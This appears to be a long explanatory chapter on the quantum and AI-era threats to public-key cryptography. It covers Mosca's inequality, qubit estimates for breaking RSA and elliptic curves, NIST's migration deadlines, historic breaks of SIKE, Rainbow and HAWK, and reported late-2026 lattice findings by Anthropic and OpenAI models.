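A quantum computer can calculate the remainders for a huge range of powers in combination. Measuring the remainder then leaves only the powers that produce it, which are evenly spaced. If the remainder in the example is 8, the powers left are 3, 9, 15, 21 and so on. Reading one of them at random would be useless, because the next run would probably give a different remainder. The machine instead applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel almost everywhere except at values that depend on the spacing. An ordinary computer can work out from one of those values that the spacing is 6.

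Doubling the length of an AES key offsets Grover's algorithm. Longer keys protect RSA far less against Shor's algorithm, because its work grows only as roughly the cube of the key length. A 4,096-bit RSA key would take about eight times as much work to break as a 2,048-bit one, and about twice as many qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. In 2017 Bernstein and three colleagues examined how long an RSA key would have to be to resist Shor's algorithm, and used a one-terabyte key as their example.

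Shor's algorithm, which would break RSA, would also find the private keys of elliptic-curve systems. NIST puts a 256-bit elliptic-curve key at the same security level as a 3,072-bit RSA key against ordinary computers, but a quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve key with far less work because it is much shorter.

### Recorded traffic and Mosca's inequality

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use a public-key method to agree on a fresh AES key, then encrypt everything after that with it. An eavesdropper can record the whole connection and keep it. If a quantum computer later breaks the key exchange, the attacker gets the AES key and can read the recording without attacking AES.

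The NSA (2026) says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later with a quantum computer. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US officials have warned for years that China and Russia are doing this. Outsiders can't tell how much traffic anyone has stored, but the attack takes few resources to prepare and the victim has no way to notice it.

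Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced the planning problem to an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to move to new systems, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old ones. If

x + y > z,

some data will become readable while it still matters, so the organisation should act now.

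Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 25 years and needs six years to replace its systems, and the machine arrives in 15 years. Then x + y is 31, more than twice z. If the hospital starts at the end of 2026, it will finish at the end of 2032, and the machine will arrive at the end of 2041. Anything the hospital sent after 2016 will still be sensitive then, so an eavesdropper can use 16 years of recordings, from 2016 to 2032. Ten of those years have already passed, and nothing can protect their traffic now. Doing the work in three years instead of six would protect three more years of traffic.

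Suppose a company needs to keep its quarterly results secret for only three months. With the same y and z, its total is 6.25 years, so it could wait more than eight years before starting.

Signatures need a separate calculation. Someone who forges a signature in 2041 can't use it to log in to a computer in 2026, so for most signatures x is close to zero, and users only have to finish replacing them before the machine exists. The exception is equipment that can't change how it checks signatures. If a car or a satellite leaves the factory with a fixed RSA key for checking software updates and stays in use for 20 years, the manufacturer has to add those 20 years to the sum. The NSA singles out such equipment because replacing the algorithm may mean replacing the hardware. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, suggests that buyers ask suppliers to demonstrate the change before signing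 a contract. If the change requires a new circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

The hardest term to estimate in the inequality is z. In a 2024 survey for the Global Risk Institute, which Mosca helped to write, 32 experts on average put the chance of such a machine within ten years at 19 to 34 per cent, depending on how their answers are interpreted. A hospital that plans around the most likely date accepts a large risk that the machine comes earlier. It makes more sense for the hospital to decide what risk is acceptable and plan for the year when the chance of such a machine reaches that level. If it will accept only a 5 per cent chance of being too late, its z is well under ten years. Lenstra and Verheul left a similar judgement to users when they asked for the last year in which a company would have trusted DES.

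### How large the machine would have to be

The main obstacle is errors. Good qubits go wrong about once in a thousand operations, and factoring a 2,048-bit number takes billions of operations. Engineers therefore plan to spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones, often hundreds, and to check them constantly for errors. They usually measure the machine's size by its number of physical qubits.

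In 2012, Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take about a billion qubits. Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå, a Swedish cryptographer, reduced the estimate to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney reduced it to less than one million in May 2025. He used a method of arithmetic that needs fewer qubits, recently proposed by French researchers, along with denser storage for idle qubits and a less resource-intensive way to carry out the hardest operations.

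In February 2026, the Australian company Iceberg Quantum described a design that would factor a 2,048-bit number with fewer than 100,000 qubits. In March, researchers at Google and several other institutions estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. A group from Caltech and Oratomic calculated that 26,000 atomic qubits could break a key of that size in days.

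| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | RSA-2048 | 1 billion | About a day |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Iceberg Quantum, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| Google and others, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
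| Caltech and Oratomic, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | Days |

Between 2012 and 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA fell by a factor of about a thousand, halving roughly every 16 months. The estimates all assume the same error rate of one in a thousand, so the fall did not come from assuming better qubits. Anyone who used only the growth of real machines to estimate z, the time until a quantum computer can break RSA, would have missed this decline.

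The drop in estimated qubits since 2019 overstates how much easier the attack has become, because the smaller machines run for longer. Gidney and Ekerå's machine would use 160 million qubit-hours (20 million qubits for eight hours). Gidney's much smaller machine would use up to 168 million, so the total work is about the same.

The lowest figures also depend on hardware that is harder to build. In 2025 Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut his estimate by another factor of ten without changing his physical assumptions. Nine months later, Iceberg Quantum achieved that reduction by changing the assumption that qubits sit in a flat grid and interact only with their neighbours. Its design needs connections between distant qubits. The Caltech design gets such connections by moving atoms with lasers, which makes each step far slower than on a superconducting chip.

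The estimates confirm that elliptic-curve systems would probably be broken first. Google's method takes at most 90 million of the most demanding operations, while Gidney's method for RSA-2048 takes about 6.5 billion. Google withheld the details of its circuit but published a cryptographic proof that it had one of the stated size, so others can check the claim without learning how to carry out the attack. If this practice spreads, planners will know how large a machine an attacker needs but will find it harder to judge how much further that size could shrink.

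### The machines built so far

By the end of 2025, different groups had each met some of the requirements. IBM had built a chip with 1,121 qubits, but its error rates were too high for Shor's algorithm. Caltech physicists had held 6,100 atoms in place as qubits, about a quarter of what the later Caltech design needs, but had not yet made them compute together. Quantinuum's Helios, with 98 qubits, had an error rate slightly below one in a thousand. On Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, each increase in the number of physical qubits per logical qubit roughly halved the errors, as error correction must do for larger machines to work.

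Gidney's design needs about 900 times as many qubits as the IBM chip has, and they must make far fewer errors and work together for days. In December 2026, Johnson wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that no computer able to break today's public-key systems existed yet and that one could be years away.

### The case against worrying

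Peter Gutmann of the University of Auckland and Stephan Neuhaus of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences think even this overstates the progress. In a 2025 paper, they reproduced the published quantum factoring records with a home computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog, which barked three times to give a factor of both 15 and 21.

The joke's serious point is that many of the records were rigged. Some researchers already knew the factors and used them to simplify the calculation until the quantum computer had almost nothing left to do. Others chose numbers whose two prime factors are nearly equal, which makes factoring easy at any size. For example, 10,403 is just below 102², and its factors are 101 and 103. One team used this trick to claim it had factored 2,048-bit numbers, and Gutmann and Neuhaus did the same on the home computer. They proposed that future experiments use random primes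 that the experimenters don't know, with no simplification beforehand. No quantum computer has come close to passing such a test with a number large enough to be interesting. Gutmann has also argued in talks that attackers rarely bother to break cryptography because software has so many other weaknesses, and that the money for migration would be better spent elsewhere.

Quantum researchers largely accept the criticism of the records but deny that the records show how far away the machine is. The number 15 is exceptionally easy to factor. Shor's algorithm builds up large powers by repeated squaring. Starting from 2, the remainders on division by 15 are 2, 4, 1, 1 and so on, and multiplying by 1 takes no work. On division by 21, they are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, and never reach 1. Gidney calculated that an honest circuit for 21 needs about 115 times as many two-qubit operations as one for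 15.

Factoring numbers slightly larger than that requires error correction, and once a machine has enough reliable qubits to correct its errors, factoring much larger numbers is comparatively easy. A 2,048-bit number takes 16 times as many logical qubits as a 128-bit one, and about 4,000 times as many operations. Aaronson has compared asking for a slightly bigger quantum factoring record to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. If he is right, the public may see no notable quantum factoring record until shortly before RSA becomes unsafe. RSA's users wouldn't get the kind of warning they had from ordinary computers, whose factoring record rose from 426 bits to 896 over three decades.

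The quantum factoring records are therefore poor evidence in either direction. Error rates and the number of working logical qubits are better evidence, and both have been improving. The sceptics' case is strongest for data with a short life, where Mosca's inequality also supports waiting. It is much weaker for the hospital, which would need to be nearly certain that no machine will exist for 31 years. Gidney did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supported NIST's plan to retire RSA in the 2030s because he didn't want security to depend on slow progress.

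### Deadlines and how they moved

In 2022 a US presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed to deprecate 2,048-bit RSA and other keys at the 112-bit security level after 2030, meaning that users could keep using them only if they accepted the risk. It proposed to disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2035.

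NIST published the final version of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) in October 2026. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), it deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030, so choosing a longer key no longer delays deprecation by five years. NIST will still disallow these algorithms after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

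In June 2026, between the draft and the final report, President Trump signed an executive order that set earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that agencies must move these systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and have until 2035 for everything else. Key exchange comes first because it protects recorded traffic. Some coverage, including *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), makes the order sound stricter than it is by saying it moves the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

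| Who must move | Early deadline | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Users of NIST standards | Old algorithms deprecated after 2030 | Disallowed after 2035 |
| US federal agencies | 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures, in the most important systems | 2035 |
| US national security systems | 1 January 2027 for new purchases | 2035 |
| UK organisations | 1 January 2031 for the most important work | 2035 |
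| EU member states | End of 2030 for high-risk uses | End of 2035 for as many other uses as feasible |
| Google | None announced | 2029 |

Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that Google set its date in March 2026. The official dates may also move again. In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) called it prudent and urgent to re-evaluate how long the old algorithms will remain adequate. Johnson reports that the agency, only six weeks after finishing its last timetable for retiring them, plans a "more aggressive" one.

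These dates set a limit on y, but organisations can't shorten y just by announcing a deadline. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, a system of signatures that protects the internet's address book. The US government told its agencies to sign their domains by December 2009 and gave them official instructions and a pilot project to practise on, but nearly 17 years later NIST's scans still find unsigned federal domains.

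The switch to post-quantum key exchange has gone much faster. A browser and a server use the new method if both support it and the old one otherwise, so they don't have to switch at the same time. Most connections that use the new method combine it with an old one, so an attacker has to break both. By October 2025, more than half of the web company Cloudflare's traffic from human visitors used post-quantum key exchange.

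The move to post-quantum signatures has barely started. Websites rely on signatures from the certificate authorities described in the last section, and a new certificate does little for a site while browsers still accept the old kind because, as with MD5, an attacker who can forge the old signatures can impersonate even a site that has upgraded. The change is complete only when browsers stop accepting the old signatures, which will cut off everyone who hasn't upgraded.

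Government buyers also have few products to choose from. By September 2026, only 16 post-quantum implementations had the certification that federal agencies require, according to *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute sees no sign that certification is speeding up.

### The US statements of 2 December 2026

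On 2 December 2026 the US government gave a new reason to hurry when it said AI companies had told it about new findings that weaken or otherwise affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In the same joint statement, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said the findings "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

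The NSA separately told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It asked them to list everywhere they use public-key algorithms, to prioritize quantum-resistant signature checks in hardware that is hard to update, and to make sure equipment has enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. The last request is meant to provide cryptographic agility, which RADIUS lacked.

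Matishak and Martin report that the NSA, in the accompanying advisory, told operators to find and remove several methods it doesn't approve for these systems. Some of them are widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. It suggested that larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap where operators can't yet upgrade. This would help only against attacks run on ordinary computers, because breaking a 3,072-bit key with Shor's algorithm takes little more than three times as much work as breaking a 2,048-bit one.

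Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports that British and Australian agencies did too. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was calmer, telling organisations with sensitive data to act urgently but keep to the dates the centre had already published, and recommending a measured approach for most other users.

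R Street Institute found the word "immediate" hard to reconcile with the advisory's steps, since most take months or years and some must be done in order. For instance, an operator can't issue new certificates before setting up the authority that signs them. The institute reads the advice as an instruction to start immediately, and warns that trying to finish immediately would cause breakdowns.

### What remains secret

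The statements fed rumours that had been circulating since November, and prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. On 5 December the government and the companies tried to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying, "The world is not ending."

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement published the same day that they were the source of the warning (Anthropic, 2026). Each company was testing unreleased models when its researchers, working independently of the other's, discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so a software update to the same algorithm would not remove them. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's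 recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards.

Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. According to Johnson, it was unclear as of 6 December whether the discoveries weaken those algorithms or break them completely. Nobody has published how much of the security margin is gone, what resources an attack would require, or whether longer keys would restore the margin. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

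Cryptographers have tried to work out the answer from the NSA's list. Hurst reports that Valsorda, who confirmed the origin of the elliptic-curve seeds, suspects that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. He bases this on the NSA wanting operators to look for P-256 and the similar Curve25519 family, while still allowing RSA and the larger curve P-384 for the certificates at the top of the chain. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's 2025 guidance already called for P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the agency would have written much the same list without any new attack.

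Google then said that its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, and it encouraged website owners to stop using P-256 for their own keys. Johnson notes that Google named no other standard and gave no reason. Fear of quantum computers would be an odd reason to single out P-256, since a machine that could break it would need only about three times as much work to break P-384. This makes Valsorda's reading more plausible, but it is still a guess about decisions made in private. Experts quoted in early December in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

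If a weakness makes some public-key system breakable on ordinary computers, z in Mosca's inequality becomes the time until someone else finds it and can afford to use it. That could be much less than 15 years, since the two companies found their results separately within months, and they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Few organisations can move that fast. Hurst and Valsorda disagree about the curves but agree that the first step is to add post-quantum key exchange now for any traffic that has to stay secret for years, since a later upgrade won't protect traffic that someone has already recorded.

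## How large to make post-quantum keys, and what attacks since have shown

The deadlines in the last section push everyone towards systems that are only a few years old. According to Cloudflare, NIST opened a public competition for post-quantum systems in 2016 and published the first three standards on 13 August 2024. Two computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. FN-DSA, another signature system that NIST picked, also relies on lattice problems.

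### Five categories instead of a number of bits

NIST compared each system with ciphers and hash functions instead of requiring a set number of bits of security, such as 128, because nobody knew what resources a step on a future quantum computer would require. A system belongs in category 1 if breaking it takes at least as much computing as finding an AES-128 key, by every measure that NIST considers relevant in practice.

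The table gives NIST's estimates in gates, which are the simplest operations on one or two bits. Testing one AES key takes about 2^15 gates, so testing 2^128 keys takes 2^143.

| Category | At least as hard as | Gates on ordinary computers | Gates on quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding an AES-128 key | 2^143 | 2^157/D |
| 2 | Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash function | 2^146 | – |
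| 3 | Finding an AES-192 key | 2^207 | 2^221/D |
| 4 | Finding a collision in a 384-bit hash function | 2^210 | – |
| 5 | Finding an AES-256 key | 2^272 | 2^285/D |

D is the largest number of gates a quantum computer can run one after another. It matters because Grover's algorithm speeds up only slightly when split across extra machines. Halving the time limit quadruples the number of machines needed, which doubles the total work.

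NIST suggested values of D, the limit on how many gates a quantum computer can run in sequence, from 2^40 to 2^96. A quantum computer running 35,000 gates a second would run 2^40 in a year, and finding an AES-128 key within that limit would take 2^117 gates in total. If it could run 2^64 in sequence, the total would drop to 2^93. The top value, 2^96, allows for qubits the size of atoms running for a thousand years.

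Quantum computers speed up the best attacks on lattices much less than they speed up a key search, so in practice classical gate counts have determined each lattice system's security category.

### The problem behind ML-KEM

ML-KEM hides its private key in a set of equations that are all slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is x = 3 and y = 7, and the arithmetic starts again at 0 after 16. Then 4x + 9y is 7 and 11x + 2y is 13. The owner adds a small error to each and publishes 8 and 12. Anyone who solves the published equations in the usual way gets x = 4 and y = 1. With two unknowns, an attacker can try every small error. ML-KEM-512 has 512 unknowns, and nobody knows an efficient way to undo that many errors. Oded Regev introduced this problem, called learning with errors, in 2005.

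An attacker can turn the equations into a lattice problem by building a lattice from them in which an unusually short step between two points reveals the secret. The tool for finding short steps is lattice basis reduction, which also broke the knapsack systems.

ML-KEM saves space by using equations whose coefficients follow a pattern. It puts the unknowns in groups of 256, which divides the table of coefficients into blocks of 256 rows and 256 columns. Within a block, each row is the row above shifted by one place, with a change of sign for the number that wraps around, so one row determines the other 255. A full table for 512 unknowns has 262,144 coefficients, but ML-KEM-512 needs only 1,024 of them. Cryptographers call a lattice with such a pattern structured and one without it unstructured. FrodoKEM, a similar system built on unstructured lattices, has a public key of 9,616 bytes at category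 1, compared with 800 for ML-KEM.

Every version of ML-KEM uses components of size 256, the ring degree n. The larger versions have more components, three in ML-KEM-768 and four in ML-KEM-1024.

### Matching the sizes to the categories

ML-KEM's designers, who originally called it Kyber, started with the best known attack, which searches for short vectors in smaller blocks of the lattice. Larger blocks take more computation. In 2008 the best method for a block of dimension b took about 2^(0.415b) steps, and by 2016 the best took about 2^(0.292b). Attacking ML-KEM-512 requires blocks of about 403 dimensions, so better methods cut the estimate from 2^167 steps to 2^118 in eight years.

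The lower figure is deliberately pessimistic. It covers only one search of one block, although a real attack would need many, and it counts each step as a single operation, although a step compares long lists of numbers. In 2020 the designers made a fuller estimate, measured in gates. For the smallest size they got 2^151.5, 8.5 bits above the category 1 threshold. They thought this could be wrong by a factor of up to 2^16 in either direction, so the low end of their range was 7.5 bits below the threshold. They recommended ML-KEM-768 for general use, and NIST later did the same.

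In 2025 Kévin Carrier and three colleagues published an improved attack and estimated its cost in the same way.

| Version | Category | Gates required | Designers' estimate, 2020 | Carrier and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 1 | 2^143 | 2^151.5 | 2^139.5 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 3 | 2^207 | 2^215 | 2^195 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 5 | 2^272 | 2^287 | 2^260 |

All three versions now fall short if only gates are counted. But the attack also needs a huge amount of memory, while a search for an AES key needs almost none. The designers estimated that attacking the smallest version, ML-KEM-512, would take 2^94 bits of memory, or about two quadrillion one-terabyte disks. Fetching data from a memory that large would take far more time and energy than a gate operation, so whether ML-KEM-512 belongs in category 1 depends on how much memory access adds to the difficulty of the attack.

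### Bernstein's dispute with NIST

NIST argued in 2022 that counting the work of memory access raised the smallest version comfortably into category 1. In October 2023 Bernstein published a long critique of this calculation. His main complaint was that NIST had multiplied two quantities that it should have added. Suppose each round of an attack takes 2^25 gates of arithmetic and one memory fetch equivalent to 2^35 gates. The round then takes the equivalent of 2^25 + 2^35 gates, barely more than 2^35. Multiplying gives 2^60 and makes the attack look like 33 million times as much work as it is.

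Dustin Moody, who leads the project at NIST, told *New Scientist* that the agency disagreed with Bernstein's analysis. He said there was no scientific certainty on the question and that intelligent people could hold different views. NIST kept the smallest version in the standard.

Bernstein had a stake in the outcome because he co-designed a rival lattice system that NIST rejected. His point about adding costs is still arithmetically correct, but it doesn't show that ML-KEM-512 falls short of category 1, because nobody can reliably estimate what a memory of that size would cost. Even so, NIST gave a firmer assurance than the evidence supported.

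The disagreement matters little for safety today. If the Bitcoin network's processors could each do 2^15 gates of this attack in the time of one hash, the whole network at its 2020 speed would need about 13 billion years to do 2^139.5 gates, even ignoring the attack's memory needs. But the estimate fell by 12 bits in five years, and the smallest version started with a margin of 8.5 bits. Moving to ML-KEM-768 removes the problem and adds only 704 bytes to a key exchange. Even on the 2025 figures, attacking ML-KEM-768 takes 2^52 times as many gates as finding an AES-128 key.

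### SIKE, Rainbow and HAWK

All these estimates are based on the best known attack. In 2022, much better attacks broke two systems that had reached the late stages of NIST's competition.

SIKE, a key-exchange system based on maps between elliptic curves called isogenies, had the smallest keys in the competition. David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed the underlying method in 2011, and the best attack on it had hardly improved since. In 2019 the designers shrank the keys because new analysis suggested that the attack was harder to carry out than they had assumed. NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round on 5 July 2022. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru released a program that found the private key for the category 1 version in about an hour on one processor core. Larger keys would not have prevented the break, since even the category 5 version took less than a day.

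Each SIKE user published extra points on the curve so that the other side could complete the exchange. Castryck and Decru broke all of SIKE using these points and a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Few of the people who knew the theorem had been looking at SIKE, but there had been a warning in 2017, when Christophe Petit used the extra points to break unusual versions of the system.

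Rainbow is a signature system from 2005 whose private key contains a hidden easy way to solve a set of quadratic equations. It had been studied for 17 years when *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, a February 2022 paper by Ward Beullens, broke the category 1 version in an average of 53 hours. Rainbow's users had more notice than SIKE's, because in 2020 Beullens had already cut the computation needed to attack that version by a factor of about a million. The designers offered to use their category 3 keys for category 1, which would have made the public key more than five times as long, at about 880 kilobytes, but NIST dropped the system.

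HAWK, a lattice-based candidate in NIST's later competition for more signature systems, failed in July 2026. The Hacker News (2026) notes that it was the only lattice system among the nine remaining candidates. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice would let an attacker work in about half as many dimensions, but they knew of no suitable symmetry. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found one. Because the work of an attack grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, halving them removes roughly half the bits of security. SentiSense's *Anthropic Finds Cryptographic Algorithm Flaws with AI Model* reports that the model worked for about 60 hours, after about two years of open review by people. HAWK's designers then withdrew it, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

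### How much the years without a break are worth

Attacks broke SIKE after 11 years of study and Rainbow after 17. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Bernstein counted such failures among the 69 systems that entered NIST's first post-quantum competition. By then, 48 per cent of them had failed. Of the 48 systems still unbroken at the end of the first round, a quarter failed later. Of the 28 that NIST picked for the second round, 36 per cent failed.

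The systems NIST picked did worse than the unbroken ones as a whole, most likely because analysts concentrated on them. Many of the others probably survived only because they got little attention, like the neglected symmetric designs that AI models later broke.

The progress of attacks on a scheme is a better guide to its security than the number of years it has been studied, but an imperfect one. Attacks on Rainbow had been needing less and less computation, which was a reason to distrust it. The lack of progress against SIKE seemed reassuring, but the scheme was then broken.

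SIKE, Rainbow and HAWK were each broken through something their designers had added to make the system smaller, faster or workable. The attack on SIKE used the extra points it published, and the general problem of finding an isogeny between two curves is still hard. Rainbow added layers to an older signature system called Oil and Vinegar, and Beullens's attack broke Rainbow but not the older system. The attack on HAWK used a symmetry of its particular lattice. ML-KEM's repeating rows are the same sort of addition.

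### Chen's algorithm

Cryptographers have had a scare about unstructured lattices too. On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a paper claiming a quantum algorithm for learning with errors, with or without structure, whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the problem's size. It required errors that were very small compared with the range of the numbers, so it did not apply to ML-KEM. But cryptographers had believed for 19 years that no such algorithm existed, and an improved version might have ended lattice cryptography altogether.

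For eight days, nobody could say whether Chen's algorithm was correct. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick then independently found an error in its ninth and last step. Chen confirmed the error, wrote that he didn't know how to fix it, and withdrew the claim.

After Chen's paper, the case that lattice problems are hard was no weaker and not much stronger than before. But the response showed that experts' confidence in that case was tentative. The standards were four months from publication, and specialists who had worked on lattices for decades took the paper seriously. They had no theorem that ruled out its result, so they had to check the argument line by line.

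### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published several papers on lattices that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company had sent drafts to the US government and independent cryptographers two weeks earlier. Some of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 people from universities and industry, which published an assessment the same day as the papers.

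The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of learning with errors. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the ring degree, k is the number of components and poly(k) is some polynomial in k.

With k fixed, this grows far more slowly than an exponential. For example, we can compare n^(log₂ n) with an exponential attack that takes the same number of operations at n = 256.

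| Ring degree n | n^(log n) | Exponential, 2^(n/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^64 |
| 512 | 2^81 | 2^128 |
| 1,024 | 2^100 | 2^256 |

Each doubling of n would add much less security than a designer might expect. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep n at 256 and grow by adding components. The number of components, k, is in the exponent of the attack's running time, so each added component makes the attack take much longer.

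CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack, made assumptions that favoured the attacker, and found that 2^1000 quantum operations would still be far too few to break even the smallest sizes, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. Seth Lloyd's hypothetical one-kilogram computer, which turns all its mass into energy for computing, would need about 7 × 10^242 years to perform that many. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) says only that the attack would take longer than the galaxy will last. The older attacks remain a much better choice, needing around 2^140 gates on ordinary computers.

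*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists FN-DSA among the standards whose strength cryptographers should reassess. FN-DSA gains security by raising the ring degree n, from 512 in its smaller version to 1,024 in its larger one. CIRG gives no figure for the computation needed to attack it.

Before the papers came out, Scott Aaronson (2026) described the result more starkly in *Now It Can Be Told*, writing that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". That was fair as a statement about growth with n. After seeing the paper, he added that its effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on k, as Tsai (2026) records in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

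The result still weakens an assumption behind ML-KEM's sizes. As Ryan explains, the most practical attacks treat a structured lattice like any other, without using its pattern. Every gate count in the earlier table is calculated the same way, on the assumption that the pattern doesn't help an attacker. That assumption is now known to be false for a quantum computer at very large n. Nobody has shown that it is false at n = 256, but the designers' estimates make no allowance for that possibility.

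CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect better versions of the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. To threaten ML-KEM-512, an improved attack would have to lower the exponent from over 1,000 to below about 140, and it would still need a large, reliable quantum computer. Anthropic said the findings lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes. It still ranks them among the strongest public-key systems available.

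Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Three of the papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG calls this meaningful evidence for their security. It is stronger evidence than the mere passage of time, because a capable attacker is known to have tried, but how strong depends on how hard the models searched. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent on each.

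Another set of attacks, which needs no quantum computer, applies the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis to structured lattices. CIRG describes their running times as slightly subexponential. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), with ChatGPT credited as the main author, sets out one version. It covers special cases, such as secrets made only of zeros and ones, and assumes a theorem from the preprints that accompanied the refutation. The attack is no practical threat. Smart's paper says the underlying algorithms have such astronomical thresholds that no concrete size can be named at which the attack would win.

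### NIST's response

On 3 December NIST said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to adopt the standards faster, starting with high-risk systems. It published no estimates of how much computation an attack would need and did not change any security category.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that this sentence seems to cover only the published lattice papers. The US government announced other, undisclosed weaknesses on 2 December, and for those the public has only Anthropic's and OpenAI's assurance that the new standards rest on different mathematics.

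CIRG also recommends continuing the move to the new standards. A quantum computer able to run the new attack could have broken RSA and elliptic curves long before, so staying with them would be riskier. Ryan advises people who already use the new standards to do nothing for now, because someone who changes keys or algorithms in a hurry is more likely to lose data through a mistake than through this attack.

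### What the hedges cost

CIRG suggests several ways to prepare for a better attack, and most of them make messages longer. The table shows how many bytes two computers exchange to agree on a key.

| System | Hard problem | Category 1 | Category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Structured lattices | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| HQC | Structured error-correcting codes | About 6,700 | About 22,000 |
| FrodoKEM | Unstructured lattices | 19,336 | 43,152 |
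| Classic McEliece | Error-correcting codes | 261,216 | About 1,045,000 |

The easiest precaution is to choose the highest level an application can support. Going from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds 864 bytes. Signal and Apple's iMessage already start conversations with the largest size, and the NSA requires it for national security systems. A larger size protects well against gradual improvements in attacks, like those that took 12 bits of security from ML-KEM-512. It also helps against Anthropic's attack, since the extra security comes from another component, but it would do almost nothing against a collapse like SIKE's.

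A hybrid combines two systems so that an attacker has to break both. heise online's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029* reports that Cloudflare has paired Kyber with elliptic curves since 2022. The usual elliptic-curve system adds only 64 bytes. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real browser connections, always paired with an elliptic curve. When SIKE was broken three years later, anyone who had recorded that traffic still had to break the curve to read it.

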